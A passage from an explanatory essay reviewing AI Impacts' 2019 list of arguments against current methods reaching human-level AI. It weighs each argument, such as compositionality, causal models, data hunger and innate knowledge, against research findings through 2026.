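# AI Impacts' 2019 list of arguments that current methods would not reach human-level AI, and how it has aged

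## What the 2019 page listed and what it meant by its terms

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, posted *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* on 12 August 2019. The page lists eleven published arguments that existing AI techniques would not lead to machines as capable as people. Each argument is about a sentence long, with notes citing the papers, books and blog posts behind it. Robert Long and Asya Bergal researched and wrote the page, and its last dated update was on 7 October 2019.

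### Deep learning in August 2019

These arguments are aimed mainly at deep learning, which makes software by training it on examples instead of writing out instructions. A neural network has layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, or weight. When the network gets a training example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the error. After enough examples, the network can detect patterns that no programmer specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine them into faces. Reinforcement learning, the other method AI Impacts mentions by name, improves a system by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

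A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Developers usually train it further afterwards. In August 2019 the best-known LLM was OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers (parameters) and was trained on about eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could write text that held together for a page or more, but that it also wrote about fires burning under water and changed subject abruptly. On topics that the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a common-sense test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, while people scored 92% or more.

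GPT-2 was close to useless for practical work. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, reported that it answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look things up. Its summaries of news stories barely beat three sentences picked at random from the story. Its English-to-French translations scored slightly below word-by-word substitution from a bilingual word list. The paper called its performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able".

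Some details in that paper look more important now than they probably did then. To get a translation, Radford and colleagues put example pairs of sentences in the prompt; to get a summary, they typed "TL;DR:" after the article. The network inferred the task from the prompt, with no change to its weights, which researchers now call in-context learning. Larger versions also did better, and the smallest of the four got no more than 1% of the factual questions right. In its August 2019 update on GPT-2, when it was still withholding the full model, OpenAI noted that the chip company NVIDIA had already trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The update also cited a study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real ones from the *New York Times*, though a person had selected the GPT-2 articles.

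### What the authors meant and how they chose

AI Impacts used "current methods" to mean techniques for engineering AI that people already knew, involving no "qualitatively new ideas". That last phrase comes from a 2017 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested that people might build machines able to replicate human behaviour without any new insight into how intelligence works. Long and Bergal acknowledged that they had not defined "current methods" precisely, and said that many of the works they cited were about machine learning (especially deep learning) and reinforcement learning.

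The page defines "human-level AI" more precisely, using a definition from a 2016 survey of AI researchers: the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That is a very high bar. A machine that outdid every living mathematician would still fall short if it could not wire a house, or if it cost more than an electrician. So an argument on the list may be right that current methods will not reach human-level AI and still be wrong about most of the milestones along the way. The absence of human-level AI in this sense therefore does little to show which arguments were good.

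Long and Bergal started from well-known criticisms of AI that they had already read, searched outwards from those, and asked colleagues who knew the field for recommendations. They included an argument if it sounded plausible to them or if they believed other researchers took it seriously. Beyond that, they took no stance on how strong the arguments were. They warned that some might be special cases of others, so the eleven entries may not all be independent.

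AI Impacts left out arguments about what goes on inside a machine. The philosopher John Searle, for instance, argued in 1980 that a program could produce all the right answers without understanding anything. AI Impacts set such arguments aside because, following the philosopher David Chalmers, it held that systems with human-level outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent. It also omitted objections that mainly weaken the case for current methods, such as the complaint that commentators had exaggerated recent progress. Showing that progress was exaggerated removes a reason for optimism but does not identify anything that deep learning cannot do.

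The authors also cited works that support pessimism, whether or not their writers were pessimists. Their most frequent source was *Deep Learning* (2018), in which Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, set out ten concerns about the method and concluded that researchers must supplement it with other techniques if they want artificial general intelligence. But Marcus did not want anyone to abandon deep learning, which he called one tool among many.

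### The eleven arguments

Long and Bergal sorted the arguments by kind of evidence. An inside-view argument is based on how a method works and what is missing from it. An outside-view argument is based on the record of similar cases, such as earlier AI methods or other hard sciences, without considering how the method works. Six of the eight inside-view arguments are about a capacity, something a mind must be able to do, that current methods supposedly cannot supply.

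Marcus wrote or co-wrote a source for each of the eight. His 2018 paper is a source for six, his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* for compositionality, and a 2015 review with the computer scientist Ernest Davis for common sense. The page also cites the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake twice, for a 2016 paper with Tomer Ullman and others and for experiments he ran with Marco Baroni in 2017. The other inside-view sources are a 1988 critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the oldest source listed, and a 2018 paper by Judea Pearl, known for his work on the mathematics of causation. The outside view relies heavily on two essays by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, *How We Got Here* and *Hard Things Today*. Its other sources are a 2018 essay by the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan and a 2010 paper by Chalmers.

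| Argument | What it claims | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside view** | | |
| Innate knowledge | Intelligence needs prior knowledge that nobody can yet train, evolve or write into a machine | Marcus 2018 |
| Data hunger | Reaching human level would take more data than people can collect or produce | Marcus 2018 |
| Causal models | A mind needs rich, flexible models of what causes what | Lake and colleagues 2016; Marcus 2018; Pearl 2018 |
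| Compositionality | A mind understands new combinations from known parts and the rules for combining them | Fodor and Pylyshyn 1988; Marcus 2001; Lake and Baroni 2017 |
| Symbolic rules | A mind learns abstract rules, where deep learning extracts statistical patterns | Marcus 2018 |
| Hierarchical structure | A mind handles parts nested within parts, like clauses in a sentence | Marcus 2018 |
| Transfer | A mind carries lessons from one task over to related ones | Lake and colleagues 2016; Marcus 2018 |
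| Common sense | A mind uses everyday knowledge to follow language and cope with new situations | Marcus and Davis 2015; Brooks, *Hard Things Today* |
| **Outside view** | | |
| Lack of progress | Tasks that researchers set decades ago, such as handling objects with a robot arm, remain unsolved | Brooks, *Hard Things Today*; Jordan 2018 |
| Past predictions | Earlier researchers wrongly expected the methods of their own day to be enough | Chalmers 2010 |
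| Other fields | Some fields took centuries to crack, and AI may be another | Brooks, *How We Got Here* |

A second copy of the page, on the AI Impacts wiki, contains a twelfth argument, headed "Long tails" and sourced to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The argument is that the world holds a vast number of unlikely situations, and a system that did not encounter them in training will probably handle them badly. This is similar to the data hunger argument, because such situations remain rare however much data developers gather. The wiki page was open to editing until at least October 2022, and it is unclear when the argument was added.

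Much of this literature criticized a different sort of system from GPT-2. Marcus described deep learning, as people mostly used it, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns, such as recognizing a cat in a picture or the word "yes" in a recording. He mentioned systems that generate things in a footnote, as a less popular use outside his scope. He did discuss networks that learn from video by predicting the next frame, without human labels, which is closely related to predicting the next word. He thought this approach was useful but expected it to leave the main problems unsolved.

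### How to tell whether an argument held up

Bergal gave her own view in a 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*. She asked whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5%, and considered the inadequacy of current methods as one possible reason to think so. She separated two versions of this worry. Deep learning might be fundamentally insufficient, for example because it cannot build causal models or because the necessary data do not exist. Or it might be sufficient in principle but too difficult in practice, so that investors lose patience after the few easy tasks have been automated. The usual example was self-driving cars, which were already years behind expectations.

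Bergal concluded that the evidence did not strongly favour either answer. She said that she lacked the technical expertise to evaluate the theories, and that she expected research over the next five years, a period that ended in 2025, to shed light on them. When a questioner asked what advance would signal human-level AI within ten years, she said she would become much more optimistic about deep learning if somebody showed that its supposed theoretical problems, such as causal models and hierarchical structure, were not real obstacles.

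AI Impacts noted on the 2019 page that each argument about a capacity combines two claims, that human-level intelligence requires the capacity and that current methods cannot produce it. A critic can reject either. Suppose a later language model no longer makes the mistake of writing about fires under water. It may have acquired something like a causal model of fire, which would cast doubt on the claim that deep learning cannot build one. Or it may have trained on so much text about fire that it avoids the mistake without a causal model, which would cast doubt on the claim that the task requires one. The list counts only performance, so the two cases are equivalent by its standard. But the two systems could still perform differently on an unfamiliar case, where the one without a causal model would have nothing else to rely on.

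Each argument on the list therefore raises three questions. Can researchers still measure the weakness it describes? Did that weakness keep machines from performing at the level they were predicted not to reach? If machines reached that level anyway, did fixing the weakness require a qualitatively new idea?

People often confuse an accurate description of how current methods learn with a barrier to human-level AI. A language model might need thousands of times more text than a child does, so it would be accurate to call it data-hungry. But data hunger would not be a barrier if developers found enough text. The outside-view arguments aren't about a specific capacity, so the way to assess them is to check whether the poor record continues, with old unsolved tasks still unsolved and confident predictions still failing.

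It is harder to settle whether a remedy was new, because the definition of "current methods" is so loose. Reasoning models, for example, are LLMs trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this kind of training became central between 2024 and 2026, partly because a computer can check the answers to many reasoning tasks automatically. Neural networks, next-word prediction and reinforcement learning were all familiar in 2019, but the recipe for combining them at this scale was new. The same is largely true of the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. On a strict reading, anything that nobody was doing in 2019 falls outside current methods. Christiano's wording suggests a more lenient reading, on which clever engineering with known parts still falls within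 current methods and only a new idea about how intelligence works falls outside them.

The choice of reading matters most for Marcus. He proposed a neurosymbolic system, which combines deep learning with symbolic AI, an approach based on explicit symbols and rules. But symbolic AI is decades old, and Marcus could already cite several early attempts to combine the two. If such a hybrid reached human level, he would have been right that deep learning needed a supplement, but on the lenient reading, the proposition at the head of the AI Impacts list, that current methods will not reach human-level AI, would be false.

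## Rules, sentence structure and causes

### Symbolic rules

Marcus's case for adding symbols to deep learning goes back to an experiment from 1997. He trained small neural networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it receives. The networks read numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, so 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. He trained them only on even numbers, then tested them on both even and odd ones. They copied the even numbers, including some that were not in the training set, and failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network returned 14 (1110).

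The network got the last digit wrong because every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training pushed the last output unit to stay off. The last input unit was also always off, and the standard training algorithm changes a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the connections from that unit never changed. Adding units or layers did not help. The training examples fit both "copy the number" and "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there", but people assume the first rule. Marcus concluded that such networks can fill gaps between their training examples but cannot extend a rule beyond them, and in 2018 he thought deep learning still had no general solution to this problem.

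An LLM might have the same defect without it showing, because it has trained on so much text that few questions fall outside its examples. One way to check is to examine the model's internal computation. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) traced how the open model Llama3-70B works out abstract rules, and found three stages. Early layers turn each word into an abstract variable, according to how it relates to the other words. Middle layers continue the pattern using only the variables. Late layers look up which word the next variable stands for. This is close to what Marcus meant by manipulating symbols, and, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out, it arises without any explicit symbolic component.

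Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens, either ABA (the third token repeats the first) or ABB (it repeats the second). To test whether a network used a variable, they altered its internal activity so that "A" became "B" at one position, and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never switched in networks trained on 200 examples, and always switched in those trained on 100,000. It switched 0% of the time with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, and close to 100% of the time with 500 or more.

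In one test that closely resembles Marcus's, Li and Webb arranged the training data so that some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B, then swapped the roles. Networks with a small vocabulary failed, much as Marcus's had failed on odd numbers. Those with a large vocabulary passed, including plain multilayer perceptrons, the type Marcus used in 1997. The patterns are only three tokens long and far simpler than language, but the result suggests that the defect Marcus found had more to do with narrow training data than with neural networks themselves.

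A model that can represent a rule can still make mistakes when applying it a hundred times in a row. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open-weight models written lists of simple arithmetic steps, each using earlier results, and asked for the final number. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step lists to 20% on 95-step lists. Many of the models were small, and none was a closed frontier model, but accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points for some models, including two of the largest, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. *LEAD* (2026) describes the same kind of decline on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and concludes that models need to split up long tasks to stay reliable.

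Small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* dependent steps right with probability *p*ⁿ, so 99% accuracy per step gives only a 14% chance of completing 196 steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a 196-step procedure for computing MD5, a standard formula that turns a text into a fixed-length code. Ordinary software did the arithmetic, while gpt-oss-120b decided what to do next and carried four large numbers from step to step. The model got the code exactly right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one, which implies about 99.75% accuracy per step. Another 71 runs ended without an answer, some because the researchers, who work for a software vendor, had stopped them during development. The model's success rate fell sharply when it could not see its earlier reasoning.

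Several of the failed runs skipped rounds 40 to 47, which a conventional program would never do. So the weakness is still measurable in LLMs, but it now looks more like unreliability than an inability to learn rules.

### Compositionality

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether neural networks could do the same, using SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands. The network reads a command such as "jump twice" and must write out the actions, JUMP JUMP. The task's difficulty depends on how the researchers split the commands between training and testing.

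| Split | What is new in the test | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" within longer commands, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Length | Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" within longer commands, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The networks did better with "turn left" than with "jump". They had seen the action of turning left in many contexts, since it also occurs in commands such as "walk left", but had seen the action JUMP only by itself. When Lake and Baroni added 32 longer commands containing "jump" to the training data, accuracy rose to 88.4%. The networks could learn to combine "jump" with other words, but only from many examples, whereas a person would need none.

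Five years later an LLM almost solved SCAN with no additional training. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with prompts that showed it how to break a long command into short ones, translate those, and build up the answer. The model scored 99.7% on the length split, compared with 16.7% when the prompt gave only commands and answers. The 16.7% score makes it unlikely that the model had memorized SCAN. But people had written the prompt's examples to cover every word's meaning, and the model answered in a shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, that a script then expanded.

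In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on a stream of small tasks in which the words kept changing meaning, so that it had to practise using new words. Its error rate was 0.22% on the "jump" split and 100% on the length split.

They also tested people on a similar task with invented words. The participants answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any they had studied. The network scored 82.4% and 77.8% respectively. In practice, people are fairly systematic, but less so than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed in their critique, and a network can match them.

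Recent results depend heavily on the training. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two LLMs with 7 and 8 billion parameters on SCAN's shorter commands, and the models scored 18% and 12% on the longer ones. Reinforcement learning raised both scores to about 23%, barely above the best network of 2017. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on SCAN for a system trained on randomly generated grammars, though it was also given a specification of SCAN's grammar. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) cautions that many near-perfect methods need extra data or unusual designs that nobody has shown to work at scale.

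Lake and Baroni's original finding therefore still holds for a network that learns SCAN from short commands alone. But it has held up badly as a barrier to current methods, because Zhou and colleagues overcame it with a better prompt for a general-purpose LLM trained to predict text.

### Hierarchical structure

Marcus argued that deep learning treats a sentence as a flat list of words, whereas sentences consist of parts within parts. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", the teenager set the record, although "the Atlantic" is right next to the verb. A system that relied on word order would have to use stand-ins for grammar, such as a word's position, and Marcus expected these to fail on unfamiliar sentences.

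LLMs still receive text as a sequence, but a transformer can relate any word directly to any earlier one, so it can learn to connect "set" with "teenager" however many words lie between them. This doesn't show that it learns a general rule for nesting. COGS, a companion test to SCAN, asks a network to translate English sentences into logical notation. Of its 21 kinds of test item, 18 put words into new roles or combinations, and three use new or more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network had an error rate of 0.87% on the first 18 kinds and 100% on the other three.

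The two LLMs that Fu and Liu trained scored between 81% and 84% on COGS. These overall scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle nesting, because a model could fail all three structural kinds of item and still score 86% if every kind counts equally.

Computer code is a more demanding test in practice, since it nests brackets, conditions and functions many levels deep, and one misplaced bracket can stop a program from running. LLMs now write long programs and formal proofs that pass computer checks, which shows that a flat input has not kept them from producing deeply nested output. This does not prove that they have a perfect internal grammar, because they get error messages and can try again.

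### Causal models

Marcus argued that deep learning finds correlations without representing what causes them. His example was that a child's height and vocabulary rise together, but growing taller does not increase vocabulary. Judea Pearl made the objection more precise by dividing causal questions into three levels.

*Association* is about which things tend to occur together, such as whether taller children know more words. *Intervention* is about what would happen if somebody changed something, such as whether a growth hormone would improve a child's vocabulary. *Counterfactuals* are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a particular child would know fewer words if she had grown less. Pearl argued that data about one level are not enough to answer questions about a higher one without further assumptions.

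In Pearl's notation, the association is P(vocabulary | height) and the intervention is P(vocabulary | do(height)). If age is the only common cause, the second can be worked out from observations:

P(vocabulary | do(height)) = Σ P(vocabulary | height, age) × P(age), summed over all ages.

Among children of the same age, height is unrelated to vocabulary, so the sum reduces to P(vocabulary), and the hormone would not change vocabulary. But the calculation requires knowing that age is the common cause, which the correlation alone does not show.

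LLMs complicate the objection because their training text is full of other people's causal knowledge, including reports of experiments, which a model can simply repeat. Researchers have therefore built tests in which remembered facts are of little use. CLadder, from 2023, describes a small causal system in words, gives some probabilities, and asks yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. GPT-4 got about 70% with a prompt that led it through the reasoning, while guessing would get about half. Corr2Cause, from the same year, lists correlations among abstract variables and asks which causal claims follow. The 17 models tested did little better than chance, and those with extra training on the task did worse when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. These scores are for models several generations old, so they are weak evidence of what LLMs can do at the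 end of 2026.

A 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues bears more directly on what prediction teaches a network. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's law of gravitation, and it predicted the planets' paths well. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and the formulas that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another, so the transformer had not needed the law to predict the orbits well.

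This supports what Marcus and Pearl say about how a network learns from passive data. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, which can read Newton's law in a textbook. An LLM with tools can also intervene for itself, for example by changing one line of a program and running it to see what happens.

### The dispute over neurosymbolic AI

Marcus believes that recent progress has proved him right, because the most successful systems combine neural networks with symbolic software. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is built on its LLM, Claude. After Claude Code's source code leaked in 2026, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. Much of the component consists of IF-THEN rules like those symbolic AI researchers wrote decades ago. He called Claude Code neurosymbolic and its success a "massive vindication".

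Marcus uses the term "neurosymbolic" broadly. His earlier essay *Five ways in which the last 3 months* also counted the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, because its developers used fixed rules to check some answers during training. If any conventional code around or behind a network is enough, almost every AI product is neurosymbolic, and the label does little to explain why some work better than others. In Claude Code, the language model rather than the rules writes the programs, and GPT-2 would be useless in the same harness.

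A robotics study from Tufts University provides better evidence for hybrids. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports that a network with a symbolic planner solved a three-block Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, while the best purely neural system managed 34%. On a four-block version that neither had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. But Marcus notes that the researchers had built the hybrid for that task.

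The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. It is 17.4 million lines long, according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

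Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave much of the credit to Alpöge's months of guidance, to Lean, which he described as symbolic AI, and to mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean. He said he had predicted that methods with checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, but he did not explicitly call the proof a vindication of neurosymbolic AI. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive feat that did not generalize to much else.

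Alpöge's own account gives the human less credit. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As for Deep Blue, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. In a comment reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus agree that checking matters, but disagree about how much of the work worth doing can be checked.

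Marcus has a good point about Lean. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 14% chance of getting through 196 steps without a checker. With a checker that catches each mistake and lets it try again, it will nearly always finish, and will need only about two extra attempts on average. In real proofs a valid step can still lead nowhere, but the same principle explains how an unreliable network can produce an argument millions of lines long. Aaronson observed that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one.

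Even so, a hybrid like this can count as current methods in AI Impacts' sense, because its parts existed before 2019. Lean dates from 2013 and mathlib from 2017, and programmers have written IF-THEN rules since the earliest computers. The page's source for the symbolic rules argument is the section of Marcus's 2018 paper that recommends hybrids. So the proof supports combining existing parts over relying on a neural network alone.

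In his later essay on Claude Code, Marcus described neurosymbolic AI as only the starting point and said that trustworthy AI would also need advances in knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. If those advances require new ideas about how intelligence works, they would support the 2019 list in a way that Claude Code and Lean do not.

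## Data, prior knowledge, transfer and common sense

### Data hunger

Marcus illustrated deep learning's need for data with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Someone who hears that definition once can say whether they have a schmister and work out that their parents probably no longer do. Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

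AI Impacts cites this passage for a stronger claim than Marcus made, that reaching human level will take more data than people can "generate or acquire". Marcus compared networks with people and concluded only that deep learning is often a poor choice where data are limited. He allowed that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique.

LLMs now have the mechanism that Marcus said was missing. If a prompt defines "schmister", the model can say whether a 15-year-old sister is one, which is a simple case of in-context learning. OpenAI tried this with made-up words in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. Told that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited and started doing "crazy farduddles". (Marcus's own word has been online since 2018, so a freshly invented one makes a fairer test.)

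This only partly answers Marcus. The model loses the new word when the conversation ends, unless the software around it stores the word. The model also had to train on trillions of words to learn how to use definitions, even though it no longer needs thousands of examples for each new concept.

Children learn language from far fewer words than LLMs do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that LLMs process. At a typical three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 25 trillion words, or roughly 300,000 to a million times as many as a child hears. Warstadt and colleagues put the usual gap at three or four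 orders of magnitude, so by this measure DeepSeek's newer model used much more text than is usual for an LLM.

The comparison slightly overstates the human advantage. Children also learn from what they see and touch, which a word count leaves out, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can write software and answer graduate-level science questions, which few 12-year-olds can do. But there is little serious dispute that people learn language from far fewer words.

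AI Impacts' version of the argument depends on how much text there is. In *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. They expected LLMs to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

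DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set is about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens. A year earlier, Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) described a model from another Chinese lab, Moonshot, that was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If the largest training sets kept doubling every year, they would reach the central estimate in about 2029 or 2030. That is well within the range that Villalobos and colleagues gave, though two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend.

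Developers have meanwhile found ways to generate data. Kimi Team built a large pipeline to produce artificial examples of a model using tools, then improved Kimi K2 with reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each of several areas, including mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Without using any more human text, a model can make thousands of attempts at a maths problem with a known answer, or a coding task with a set of tests, and learn from the ones that succeed.

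With this kind of training, developers are more likely to run short of good tasks and reliable ways to check the answers. This is a smaller problem in mathematics than in counselling. When no program can check the answers, developers often use another network to score them, and the accuracy of its scores limits how good the training can be.

Marcus was right about the comparison with people, and the gap has widened. The stronger claim has not come true for text, code or mathematics, where data have so far been plentiful enough for rapid progress. It could still be true of human-level AI as AI Impacts defines it, because that includes manual work such as plumbing, for which nobody has trillions of recorded examples.

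### Innate knowledge

The innate knowledge argument is that intelligence relies on prior knowledge that nobody can yet train into a machine, evolve in one or write out by hand. AI Impacts supports it with section 3.1 of Marcus's paper, which it also cites for data hunger. That section mentions an experiment in which seven-month-old babies learned abstract, language-like rules in two minutes, which suggests that babies start with something useful.

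Section 3.6, on prior knowledge, fits the argument better. In it, Marcus complained that deep learning researchers deliberately leave out existing knowledge. One team had trained a network to predict how towers of blocks would fall, and the network had to learn the physics from pixels, although Newton's laws were available. He added that putting such knowledge into a network was not straightforward. But his complaint is partly about researchers' habits, and neither section discusses artificial evolution, so the argument on the AI Impacts page goes further than its source.

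A learner that starts with more knowledge needs less experience. One way to test the argument is therefore to give a network no built-in knowledge and about as much experience as a child has, and see whether it learns what a child learns. Researchers have done this with both video and language.

#### Physics from video

Psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring whether they look at it longer. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of V-JEPA, a network from Meta. V-JEPA trains on videos with parts hidden, and predicts an abstract summary of each missing part instead of its exact pixels. The researchers showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible,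 and measured how far its predictions were from what happened next. On a test called IntPhys, the error was larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs.

Garrido and colleagues concluded from their work on V-JEPA that a network can acquire intuitive physics without any hardwired knowledge of objects. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70%, although it replayed that video until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of footage. V-JEPA scored close to chance on tests of whether solid objects can pass through each other and of what happens when they collide.

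Later results were much worse. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues used a harder test, IntPhys2, with moving cameras, shadows and more natural obstructions. They also trained V-JEPA on video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children.

| Learner | Training video | Test | Accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | About 15 years | IntPhys | 98% |
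| V-JEPA | About 15 years | GRASP | 66% |
| V-JEPA | About 15 years | InfLevel | 62% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | IntPhys2 | 54% |
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | IntPhys2 | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours | IntPhys2 | 52% |
| People | | IntPhys2 | 96% |

More than a million hours of extra video made no real difference on IntPhys2, which counts against the idea that these networks only need more data. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks may need to learn from movement and action as well as from watching, and note that 472 hours is a small fraction of what a child sees.

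A different design did better with children's video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the frame being predicted, which forced it to separate what objects look like from how they move. Trained on 868 hours of video filmed from young children's point of view, or about three months of waking life, it scored close to 100% on most parts of a physics test in which a hand moves one or two objects. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well.

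The researchers had designed that test themselves, and it was fairly easy. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. The test did not cover whether objects continue to exist when out of sight.

Aw and colleagues also note that "innate" can refer to the learning machinery or to the knowledge itself. Their network had special machinery but no built-in facts about objects. Marcus made a similar exception for convolution, a way of wiring image networks so that they recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. Developers have been building in such machinery for decades, so the claim that nobody can build in prior knowledge is false if machinery counts. If only knowledge counts, the video experiments do not yet show whether a child's amount of experience is enough without built-in knowledge.

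#### Grammar from a child's worth of words

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from examples alone, so they must be born with some constraints on what a grammar can be. Ordinary LLMs cannot settle this because they train on far more text than a child hears. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words.

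In the first year, the winning entries beat Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, on the challenge's own tests. But Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed several years of this work in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* and found that no model had consistently reached human level. In the most common test, a model gets two sentences that differ in one point of grammar and should rate the grammatical one as more probable. The best model in the review chose correctly 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score about 90%.

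The models did worse on the rarer constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on these overall, and was barely better than chance at forming questions. Training on up to 50 million words did not fix that. Many of the models also went through their training text up to 10 times, which a child cannot do.

Adding images or interaction to training has not helped so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no earlier BabyLM entry trained on both images and text beat the organizers' baselines, and that no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries.

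Bazin and colleagues conclude that LLMs have not refuted Chomsky's argument, and that the models' failures do not prove it either. This matters more for linguistics than for the AI Impacts list, because LLMs trained on trillions of words write grammatical English without any built-in grammar. If babies do have an innate head start in learning language, developers have made up for it with data.

### Transfer

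In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. DeepMind's game-playing systems became very good at it. According to a popular video, one of them realized after four hours of training that the best strategy was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at Vicarious, an AI startup, then tested A3C, a newer DeepMind system, on slightly altered versions of the game. It failed when they moved the paddle to a different height, and when they added a wall in the middle of the screen.

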